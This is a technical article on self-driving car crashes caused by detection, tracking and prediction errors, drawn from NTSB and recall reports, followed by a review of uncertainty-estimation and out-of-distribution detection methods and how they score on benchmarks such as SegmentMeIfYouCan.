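Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through newer software. It reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the new version contained other changes, so we can't tell from the result how much keeping the history helped.

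The operator was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators and poor assessment of risks. Uber had designed its software to rely on the operator in emergencies but had done too little to make sure that operators were watching the road.

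### A bus with a hidden half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the defect notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the crash to a prediction error. When the bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car, the software perceived both of its sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front section from view, and then the bus slowed.

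The rear section of an articulated bus follows the front one, so predicting the rear's movement from the front is sensible while the front is visible. Cruise's software kept doing this after the front had disappeared from view. It inferred that the front was still moving forward and the rear would follow, even though the rear was visibly slowing down. The taxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*. Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

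In this account, the software labelled the bus correctly. It erred by relying on an old estimate of a hidden part of the bus instead of a current measurement of the visible rear section. The growing gap between the rear section's predicted and actual positions could have served as a warning, but Cruise did not describe any check that compared them.

Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and 300 vehicles were running it. Cruise updated the whole fleet two days after the crash and reported no other collisions from the same cause. However, its notice describes the remedy only as a new release, so outsiders can't tell whether Cruise corrected the software's general reliance on outdated estimates or only its handling of buses.

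### Two cars, one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the traffic lane on the right. A driverless Waymo approached from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop. Several minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

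Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Waymo did not publish the predicted path, but the likely mistake was to assume that the pickup would move as cars normally do, roughly in the direction they point or directly backwards when reversing. A motion model that relies on this will expect a pickup angled across two lanes to leave one of them soon. The tow truck instead pulled this pickup straight down the road, still at an angle.

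The sensors apparently detected the pickup, since the software was predicting its motion. The data probably also showed that the predictions were wrong. If the software repeatedly predicted that the pickup would move out of the lane, each new measurement contradicted it, and Waymo's word "persistent" suggests that this went on for some time. A general check for objects that repeatedly depart from their predicted paths could have slowed the car without any information about tow trucks, though it might also have reacted to every erratic driver.

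The second collision happened because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in nearly the same situation. Human drivers differ in their habits and levels of attention, so one driver's mistake with an odd-looking pickup doesn't make it very likely that another will repeat it. Risk estimates that treat each encounter as independent are therefore inaccurate when several cars from one fleet meet the same hazard. The pickup was moving through Phoenix on a public road, and the second car received no warning after the first collision.

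Running the same software on many cars also makes repairs faster. Waymo began sending out a fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 affected vehicles and dates the affected software back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for up to 21 months before a car met the situation that exposed it. Waymo called that situation exceptionally rare. Both collisions happened at low speed, with no passengers aboard and no injuries.

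### Crossing trailers and Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise. Two fatal crashes in Florida therefore differ from the cases above, because in both, the driver was supposed to step in when the car failed to react to a truck.

In May 2016, near Williston, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a trailer that was turning across its path. The weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car. According to the NTSB, the car's data contained no sign that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Autopilot didn't slow down, the collision warning didn't sound and the automatic brakes didn't engage. Investigators couldn't check what the camera had captured because the images they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

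The system missed the truck without giving a confidence score, and the car's driver did not compensate. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was active, it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, showed him seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes. Police cited the truck driver for failing to yield.

As the NTSB described them, Tesla's September 2016 changes concerned the driver. Warnings came sooner, and after three in one trip, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. These changes addressed driver inattention but left open whether the car would detect another trailer.

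In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach just before dawn. The car was travelling at 69 mph and the truck at about 11 mph. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla told investigators that Autopilot's vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as it crossed, and that the camera's detections never matched the radar's.

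The automatic brakes needed the camera and the radar to agree. Suppose each sensor detects a real obstacle 95% of the time, reports a nonexistent one in 1% of empty scenes, and makes errors independently of the other. Requiring both to agree cuts false reports to 0.01% of empty scenes, but the brakes then respond to only about 90% of real obstacles. The rule makes sense for a system that leaves the remaining obstacles to a human driver. But it also means the brakes do nothing when the sensors disagree, even though disagreement might be a reason for caution.

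Agreement might not have been enough in this case. Tesla said it had not designed the collision warning or the automatic brakes to respond to crossing traffic, such as the trailer, or to prevent crashes at high speed. It added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay the system in classifying something as a threat or prevent it from doing so, and the trailer was hard for the system to recognise.

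Trucks often crossed that road. Security officers at the farm beside the crash site estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles entered or left each day, and the surrounding five miles had 34 side roads and private driveways. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Tesla argued that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. That leaves the driver responsible for a limit the car could have enforced, since, as NTSB pointed out, Level 2 systems can already assess what type of road they are on.

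NTSB attributed the Delray Beach crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Autopilot detected no pressure on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash, but at that speed it would have waited about 25 seconds before warning him. NTSB also listed Tesla's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving and did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. After the earlier Williston crash, NTSB had recommended better monitoring of drivers and limits on where such systems operate, and Tesla had not formally responded to either recommendation.

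### Official findings from 2025 and 2026

More recent recalls involve cars with no driver to supervise them. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour at speeds above 40 mph. According to NHTSA (2025), the fault could arise when another vehicle slowly approached from the side and then stopped.

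Prediction software commonly outputs several possible paths for each object, with a probability for each. If "pulls out" and "stops" have similar probabilities, the planner has a reason to leave room for both, but if one of them has a probability of 0.98, the planner may commit to it. A late correction is harder at higher speeds. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 40 mph, compared with 9 metres from 25 mph. Zoox blamed a crash on an "inaccurately confident" forecast of what a car would do, rather than on a wrong label. It did not publish the probabilities, so it's unclear how confident the forecast was. Goytia (2025), in *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After Software-Linked Crash*, reported that the recall covered 270 vehicles. Zoox finished updating its driverless cars on public roads by 17 April.

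A month later, Zoox reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that its software could lose track of a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, right beside the vehicle, and that the vehicle might then move off. The company considered this highly unlikely while the vehicle was in motion. The planner receives the same information whether the tracker has dropped a person or the person has walked away, so it may treat an occupied space as empty.

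Waymo's recall of November 2026 concerns a collision that happened after a car temporarily lost sight of an officer whose directions it had followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car enthusiast site's summary of the recall notice, gives the sequence. On 8 May 2026, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

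Cruise's software kept an assumption about a hidden object for too long, while Waymo's seems to have discarded an instruction too soon. A fixed rule for how long to remember hidden things would probably fix one of these cases and worsen the other. How long the software keeps a memory should instead depend on what would make that memory out of date. The visible rear of a slowing bus is good evidence that the front has slowed too, but a van passing in front of an officer is no evidence that the officer has changed the signal.

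### Where each error entered

The recall notices for driverless cars are short, and the companies that made the errors wrote them. A fault that a company calls "prediction" may have started with a poor measurement of an object's shape or speed. The federal recall form has a field for any warning that can occur before a fault. Cruise reported nothing there for the bus, Waymo reported nothing for the pickup, and Zoox entered "not applicable" for the April crash. The field makes most sense for cars with a driver to warn, so these entries are little evidence of whether the software was uncertain. The table therefore lists signs of trouble that the published accounts describe or imply.

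Both complete detection failures involve a driver-assistance system, and none of the recalls above was attributed to a wrong label. There are too few cases to establish a pattern, but this may be because driverless cars have better detectors, or because some mistakes are more likely than others to lead to a recall notice.

| Where the error entered | Case | What went wrong | Possible sign of trouble |
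|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Williston, 2016 (Tesla) | No record that the system identified the crossing truck | None in the recorded data |
| Detection | Delray Beach, 2019 (Tesla) | Camera detected the truck inconsistently and never matched the radar | The gaps and the disagreement between sensors |
| Labelling, then tracking and prediction | Tempe, 2018 (Uber) | Labels alternated, and the software dropped the history at each change | The alternating labels |
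| Tracking | Second Zoox recall, 2025 | Software could lose a person right beside the vehicle | A nearby person vanishing from the track list |
| Tracking or planning (unclear) | Officer directing traffic, 2026 (Waymo) | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer | The officer disappearing behind traffic |
| Prediction | San Francisco, 2023 (Cruise) | Software assumed that the hidden front of a bus was still moving | The visible rear section slowing down |
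| Prediction | Phoenix, 2023 (Waymo) | Software misjudged the path of a pickup on tow, twice | The pickup's direction of travel not matching its angle |
| Prediction | Las Vegas, 2025 (Zoox) | Software was too confident about another car's behaviour | None described |

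## Why uncertainty estimates miss confident errors

In the Tempe crash, the changing labels were a warning that Uber's software did not use. Researchers have tried to get a similar warning from the network itself by having it output an uncertainty estimate with each label, so that a car could slow down whenever the estimate rose. But on tests with obstacles in the road, the best-known methods have often done badly, sometimes worse than the plain confidence score.

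### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the scene or the sensor. A dark shape far down the road at night may cover only six pixels, and a bin and a crouching person could produce the same six, so more training images wouldn't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A bear in good light may fill half the picture, but the network has never trained on one. Adding bears to the training set would reduce this uncertainty, so it is the kind that matters most for corner cases.

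The line between the two depends on the system. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the network and its inputs. The dark shape may be impossible for a network to identify from camera images alone but clear to one that also receives lidar data.

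A single set of softmax confidences does not show why a network is uncertain. If a network gives "truck" 0.5 and "building" 0.5, the image may be blurred or the object may be unfamiliar. Many methods therefore produce several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ.

### How an ensemble measures disagreement

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the members have the same design and training data. They differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions.

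The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its confidence over the classes. For a prediction p with confidences pₖ,

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the confidence. With two classes it reaches its maximum, 1, when each has half. For an ensemble of M members, the formula is

epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of the M members' own entropies

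The first term, predictive entropy, is the total uncertainty. The second is the members' individual uncertainty, which counts as aleatoric. The remainder is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the members.

Suppose a garden shed has fallen off a trailer onto the road, and the five ensemble members have only the classes "truck" and "building". The table shows three possible outcomes.

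| Five scores for "truck" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.1414 | 0.1399 | 0.0015 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.973 | 0.141 | 0.832 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, all five members are wrong and the estimate is almost zero, as it would be for a real truck. In the middle row, three members are confident that the shed is a truck and two are confident that it's a building. Ensembles are good at catching this kind of disagreement. A blurred image might produce the result in the bottom row. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty separately, compares this outcome to several doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis.

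Predictive entropy alone is nearly the same in the middle and bottom rows. Shoeb and colleagues conclude that it reliably identifies unknown objects only when the data contain no ambiguous familiar objects. Street scenes contain many of these.

### Dropout and evidential outputs

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and five times as much storage. Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from a single network. Ordinary dropout is a training method that sets a random fraction of the network's units to zero at each step so that no unit relies too heavily on particular others. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The software runs the same image through the network, say, 20 times, with different units set to zero each time, and then applies the ensemble formula to the 20 predictions.

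The method requires no extra training, but the car has to process every frame 20 times. At ten frames a second, that allows 5 milliseconds per pass if the passes run one after another. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the method also tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, because all the thinned networks come from one set of weights and stay close to a single solution. The dropout rate affects the estimate too, and developers also use it to stop the network from memorising its training images.

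Evidential networks need only one pass. For each of K classes, the network outputs a positive number κₖ instead of a confidence. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible list of class confidences. If S is the sum of all the κ values, the expected confidence in class k is κₖ / S, and the uncertainty, in the form that Schmidt and colleagues use, is

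u = K / S

With three classes and κ values of 1, 1 and 1, each class has a confidence of one third and u is 1, meaning the network has no evidence for any class. With values of 20, 20 and 20, the confidences are the same, but u falls to 0.05 because the network has plenty of evidence, split equally among the classes. Values of 58, 1 and 1 also give a u of 0.05, with a confidence of 0.97 in the first class.

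In principle, this improves on softmax, which can't distinguish an absence of evidence from conflicting evidence. But the network has to learn to output small totals for unfamiliar objects, and ordinary training data contain none. If the shed looks enough like a truck, the network can output 58, 1 and 1. Gillis and Trappenberg list overconfidence on very unfamiliar inputs among the method's known weaknesses. Some variants train on stand-ins for unknown objects, and others estimate how densely the training data cover each region of the network's feature space.

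Schmidt and colleagues tested two evidential networks on Lost and Found, a dataset of street images with small obstacles. The weaker network had an AUPRC of 55.8% and an FPR95 of 26.1%, and the stronger one had an AUPRC of 66.6% and an FPR95 of 16.8%. Light artificial fog raised the weaker network's FPR95 to 45.4% but barely changed the stronger one's.

They also averaged the uncertainty over all the pixels of each image to test whether it would reveal an unfamiliar country or unusual weather. Both networks had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes. On images from India, the weaker network scored 9.5 on the scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, which means it was usually less uncertain about Indian streets than about streets like those in its training set. The stronger network scored 70.2 on the Indian images, but only 18.5 on another German dataset recorded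 with different equipment.

When Schmidt and colleagues instead measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training images, the weaker network's features scored 99.8 on India. The difference was therefore present inside the network but missing from its uncertainty output. They attribute this partly to the averaging, which hides patterns across the image, and partly to the lack of training on unfamiliar data.

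### Mistakes the members share

Suppose each of five networks mislabels fallen sheds 10% of the time. All five would be wrong together once in 100,000 encounters if their errors were independent, but perhaps as often as once in ten if the errors had a shared cause. The members of an ensemble have the same training images, labels, class list and design. If the images never show a large box-shaped object on the road that isn't a truck, training with different random seeds doesn't add one. If the class list doesn't include bears, every member will mislabel a bear, and the only possible warning is that they choose different wrong labels.

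Gillis and Trappenberg report that networks with different random seeds settle on clearly distinct solutions, and they credit this for the good performance of ensembles. But two distinct solutions can still treat a particular unknown object the same way.

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from outside driving. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found an extreme case in networks that process linked data points. Independently trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing on shifted data where their errors grew. The paper calls this "epistemic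 collapse" and says it departs sharply from classic deep learning settings, so image networks are probably less prone to it.

Reducing the computation an ensemble needs can bring the problem back. Members often share their early layers, called the backbone, and *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) warns that such members tend to converge on the same function. It proposes a training penalty that pushes them apart, and reports diversity comparable to a full ensemble with about the computation of one network. Cars have limited computing power and several cameras to process, so an ensemble that needs little computation may be the only practical kind.

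### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

A network's early layers convert the image into a list of features. Training preserves the distinctions that separate the listed classes but does little to preserve others. If a flat grey side and a rectangular outline are enough to identify trucks, the features may leave out the shed's door and window. The shed then produces almost the same features as a truck, and the later layers can't tell them apart. Estimating uncertainty only in the last layer can't fix this, because the information that would distinguish them is already lost.

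One remedy is to constrain the network's layers so that very different inputs get very different features. Gillis and Trappenberg report that SNGP, a method of this type, matches a full ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, while using close to the computation of a single network. They also cite findings that the reliability of such single-pass estimates depends heavily on the network's design and training.

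### Scores in the wrong places

An unknown object may go unnoticed even when its uncertainty score is raised, because other pixels score higher. Pixels along the border between a sidewalk and a hedge are ambiguous, since each covers a bit of both, and their entropy is high in every scene. In one lidar scene from *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, 2025), an ensemble had high entropy along the edge between sidewalk and vegetation but completely missed a placard.

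Unknown objects also cover very few pixels, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In one widely used set of obstacle images, normal road pixels outnumber obstacle pixels by about 326 to 1. If 1% of the road pixels score higher than the obstacles, a threshold that catches every obstacle pixel also flags more than three road pixels for each one.

Detectors that draw boxes estimate uncertainty only for the boxes they draw. If all five networks in an ensemble miss a sofa on the motorway, there is no box and therefore no uncertainty estimate. If one of the five detects the sofa, that gives a weak signal, but it looks the same as a false alarm by one network. Segmentation networks avoid this gap by scoring every pixel, so they are better for testing whether uncertainty estimates work.

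Conformal prediction doesn't close these gaps either, despite its mathematical guarantee. It replaces a single label with a set of labels, such as "truck or building", and uses checked examples to make the set contain the right label at least, say, 99% of the time. As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, the guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so it can fail for particular groups, and it assumes that new inputs resemble the checked examples. A corner case can belong to a group for which the guarantee fails, and it can also differ from the checked examples. If the system has no label for bears, no set of its labels can contain the right answer for a bear.

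### The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is a public test for methods that look for unknown objects pixel by pixel. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web with 26 types of unusual object, which can be anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track is closer to driving and has 327 images with 388 obstacles. The researchers placed 31 types of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them at various distances. As described earlier, the plain softmax method had an AUPRC of 15.7% on this track.

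Scoring in the obstacle track covers only the road surface and the obstacles on it. This excludes borders between buildings and sky, so many of the false alarms must come from the road itself, for example from unusual surfaces. Chan and colleagues keep the correct labels private, and participants submit their predictions for scoring, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

Each method scores every pixel and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to obstacles, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the method flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95% and an AUPRC of about 0.3%, which is the share of counted pixels that belong to obstacles.

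Large objects dominate these pixel measures, so the benchmark also groups neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and compares them with the obstacles. An obstacle counts as found if the overlap between it and the flagged regions that touch it, divided by their combined area, exceeds a threshold. The combined area excludes any part that belongs to another obstacle, so a region that covers two adjacent obstacles isn't penalised. A flagged region counts as false if too little of it lies on an obstacle. The benchmark combines missed obstacles and false regions in an F1 score, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

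The pixel figures below come from Shoeb and colleagues' 2025 survey. The region counts come from Chan and colleagues and use an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Method | AUPRC | FPR95 | Obstacles found (of 388) | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 62 | 1,503 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.88% | 50.3% | 13 | 2,784 |
| Ensemble | 1.06% | 77.2% | 23 | 3,768 |

To catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the ensemble would have to flag more than three quarters of the normal road. Even at the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, it flagged more than 11 false regions per image and missed 94% of the obstacles.

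The test is lenient in some respects. Choosing that threshold requires correct labels, and Shoeb and colleagues object that developers rarely have many of these for unknown objects. The benchmark also provides the location of the road, which a car has to work out, often with another network. It discards flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels, which hides scattered false alarms but may also remove correct detections of small debris.

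### How far the poor results generalise

The ensemble also did badly on the benchmark's other data. Its AUPRC was 17.7% on the anomaly track, compared with about 14.4% for random scores, and 2.9% on Lost and Found with people and bicycles removed. Dropout did very badly on the obstacle track, but it beat softmax slightly on the anomaly track (28.9% to 28.0%) and clearly on Lost and Found (36.8% to 30.1%). Its poor result on the obstacle track may have more to do with the strange road surfaces and weather there than with the obstacles themselves.

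An ensemble would not normally do so much worse than a single network's softmax score, because averaging several networks usually gives predictions at least as good as a typical member's. The simplest explanation is that the ensemble's members were weaker than the network behind the softmax entry. Chan and colleagues let participants in the benchmark choose their own network and training data, so the ranking compares whole systems, and much of the gap between 1.06% and 15.7% may not be due to the uncertainty method.

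Softmax entropy reached an AUPRC of 42.7% and an FPR95 of 4.3% on these images with a stronger network that used DINOv2, a large image encoder pretrained without labels. That AUPRC is nearly three times that of the older softmax entry, although the score is just as simple. This suggests that good features do more for detecting unknown objects than a sophisticated uncertainty formula applied to poor ones, but 42.7% is still far below what a car would need.

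The choice of formula also complicates the comparison. Shoeb and colleagues describe ensemble methods in this field as using predictive entropy, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. They also cite a finding that the disagreement term can capture epistemic uncertainty where entropy from a single network fails. The low benchmark figures may therefore be poor evidence of how the full formula would perform with strong ensemble members.

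### A lidar test with one shared network

Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner made a fairer comparison by giving every method the same network design. They converted lidar scans from SemanticKITTI, a public labelled dataset, into images 64 pixels high and 1,024 wide. The network trained on 19 classes but not on the outlier class, which contains uncommon things such as bins, placards and animals. Each method then had to identify the outlier pixels.

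Their own method works on the 32 features that the network computes for each pixel. It models the features of each class's training pixels as a mixture of two Gaussians, or bell curves. An ordinary mixture uses one best estimate of each curve's centre and width, but this hierarchical version gives each centre and width a probability distribution based on the training data. For a new pixel, the software draws 20 sets of curves from these distributions and finds the class that fits best under each set. The epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of those 20 results.

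| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 70.4% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.6% | 13.7% | 75.9% |
| Ensemble | 73.0% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary Gaussian mixture | 87.6% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| Hierarchical Gaussian mixture | 91.1% | 37.7% | 40.1% |

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. With the same network, the ensemble beat softmax by about five points of AUPRC, so its nearly fifteenfold deficit on the obstacle track doesn't hold here. But its FPR95 was no better. Most of the fall in FPR95 came from the ordinary mixture, before any sampling, which again suggests looking at the features.

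An FPR95 of 40% is still far too high for a braking signal. However, some of the false alarms were for fences, poles and cyclists that the network had mislabelled. The test counts these warnings as errors because the objects aren't unknown, but a car needs warnings about mislabelled cyclists. Like ensembles, the hierarchical mixture can miss an unknown object when its predictions agree. If all 20 sets assign the object to "car", its uncertainty is zero.

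Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner did not test the ensemble formula. They scored the ensemble and dropout by predictive entropy, arguing that the split into two kinds of uncertainty is undefined for unknown objects. The probability of a label given an input is their joint probability divided by the probability of the input, and both are close to zero for an unknown object. Software can still compute the formula, because five networks always give five predictions. The argument casts doubt on what the result means, but only an experiment could show whether it is useful.

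### When ensembles help

Ensembles have a much better record on ordinary image classification. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, to compare a single network, dropout, a full ensemble and BatchEnsemble, a smaller ensemble whose members share most of their weights. The full ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration, and was the best at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy fell from 95.2% on normal test images to 57.5% on heavily corrupted versions, while disagreement among its members rose from 0.037 to 0.176, as a warning signal should.

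In driving, the nearest equivalents are familiar objects in bad conditions, such as a car seen through heavy spray, and known classes with few training examples. In both cases the correct label is one of the model's classes, and ensemble members that have learned slightly different rules are likely to disagree about it. But some of the benefit comes from averaging predictions rather than from measuring uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work showing that the advantage of ensembles narrows once developers calibrate the individual members.

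The CIFAR-10 ensemble was also poorly calibrated on heavily corrupted images, despite disagreement among its members. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 21 percentage points, compared with less than one point on normal images.

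## Detectors trained to flag unknown objects

Networks trained only on familiar classes are never taught how to respond to unknown objects, so even five of them may agree on the wrong label. In outlier exposure, developers add stand-in unknown objects to street images and train the network to score them low for every known class, hoping that it will do the same for objects that weren't in its training data.

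### Pasting objects into street scenes

The street images usually come from Cityscapes and the stand-ins from COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with an outline around each object. Software cuts out an object whose class is not on the driving list, such as an elephant, and pastes it into a street image at a random size and place. *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) gives the formula:

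new image = (1 − m) × street image + m × outlier image

The mask m is 1 for every pixel of the pasted object and 0 everywhere else, so each pixel comes from one of the two images. The same formula combines the labels, which marks the pasted pixels as outliers.

Training then uses two penalties. On ordinary pixels, the network gets the usual penalty for low confidence in the correct class. On outliers, the original version of the method, as *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes it, penalises any departure from an even split among the n known classes:

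penalty = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

With three classes, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give "car" a confidence of 0.94 and a penalty of 2.40. An even split has the lowest possible penalty, 1.10, so training pushes the network away from classifying the pasted elephant as a car.

Finally, developers choose a threshold. The software flags every pixel whose outlier score, such as the entropy of its confidences, is above the threshold. In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues warn that the useful scores of some methods lie in a narrow range, so a small change in the threshold can change the results a lot. AUPRC doesn't show this sensitivity because it averages over all thresholds.

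The survey also contains a fair test of how much outlier exposure helps, because the network design stayed the same. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, scoring pixels by softmax entropy gave an AUPRC of 42.7%. After training on COCO outliers, AUPRC rose to 81.5% and FPR95 fell from 4.3% to 1.0%. On Lost and Found without its people and bicycles (usually called LostAndFound-NoKnown), AUPRC rose from 36.9% to 85.4%. Overlap with the correct labels on the known classes dropped by about two points, which matters because known objects are far more common than unknown ones.

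Shoeb and colleagues worry that networks may learn to recognise the particular outliers in their training set rather than unfamiliar objects in general, and note that little research has examined how the choice of outliers affects the results. Networks may also learn what a pasted object looks like, so the survey leaves out a popular test set whose obstacles were pasted into the images.

### RbA: rejected by every class

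*RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) starts from Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes regions and classifies each one instead of classifying pixels separately. Mask2Former has a fixed number of learned slots called object queries. Each query outputs a confidence for each class and a mask that gives every pixel a membership score between 0 and 1. To get a pixel's score for "car", the software multiplies each query's "car" confidence by the pixel's membership score for that query and adds up the results.

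After training, most queries specialise in one class. Nayal and colleagues tested this by hiding all the queries except the specialist for a given class. For most classes, the specialist did about as well alone. Accuracy fell only for rare classes such as train, truck and bus. Each query therefore works much like a separate yes-or-no test for its class, and an unknown object can fail all of them. The outlier score is

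RbA = −(tanh L₁ + tanh L₂ + … + tanh Lₙ)

where Lₖ is the pixel's score for class k, and tanh is a function that squeezes positive numbers into the range from 0 to 1. A value near 0 means that every class has rejected the pixel. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| Pixel | Road | Car | Pedestrian | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a car | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.76 |
| Edge between car and road | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.89 |
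| Sofa on the road | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

A method that uses only the highest class score would treat the edge pixel as suspicious, since that score is 0.50. RbA adds the two moderate scores and treats the pixel as familiar, which removes many of the false alarms that entropy-based methods produce along borders.

RbA works without training on outliers, but such training improves it. Nayal and colleagues pasted COCO objects into Cityscapes images and retrained only 0.21% of the network's parameters, penalising any class score on the pasted pixels. On the obstacle track, this raised AUPRC from 87.9% to 95.1% and cut FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. They report no loss on the known classes, but Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points in their own experiments, so the result may depend on the set-up. Shoeb and colleagues also consider the network, whose image encoder alone has about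 200 million parameters, impractical for real-time use in a car.

### Likelihood ratios

A different approach asks whether a pixel's features are more typical of unknown objects than of known ones. For features x, the likelihood ratio is

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_out is the probability density of those features among unknown objects and p_in is their density among known ones. A method that used p_in alone would flag anything rare, including trains and other uncommon known classes. Suppose a train's features have a density of 0.001 among known objects and 0.0001 among unknown ones. The ratio is 0.1, so the train counts as known. A sofa might have the same density of 0.001 among known objects but 0.02 among unknown ones, which gives a ratio of 20.

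Estimating the two densities is difficult, but Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid it. They train a small classifier to tell the features of known pixels from those of pasted outliers. If c is its probability that a pixel is an outlier, and the two groups count equally, Bayes' rule gives

LR(x) = c / (1 − c)

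A probability of 0.9 therefore means a density ratio of 9. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test detects more outliers than thresholding this ratio does at the same false-alarm rate. But the guarantee requires the true densities, and nobody has a representative sample of every unknown object, so COCO objects are used as a substitute.

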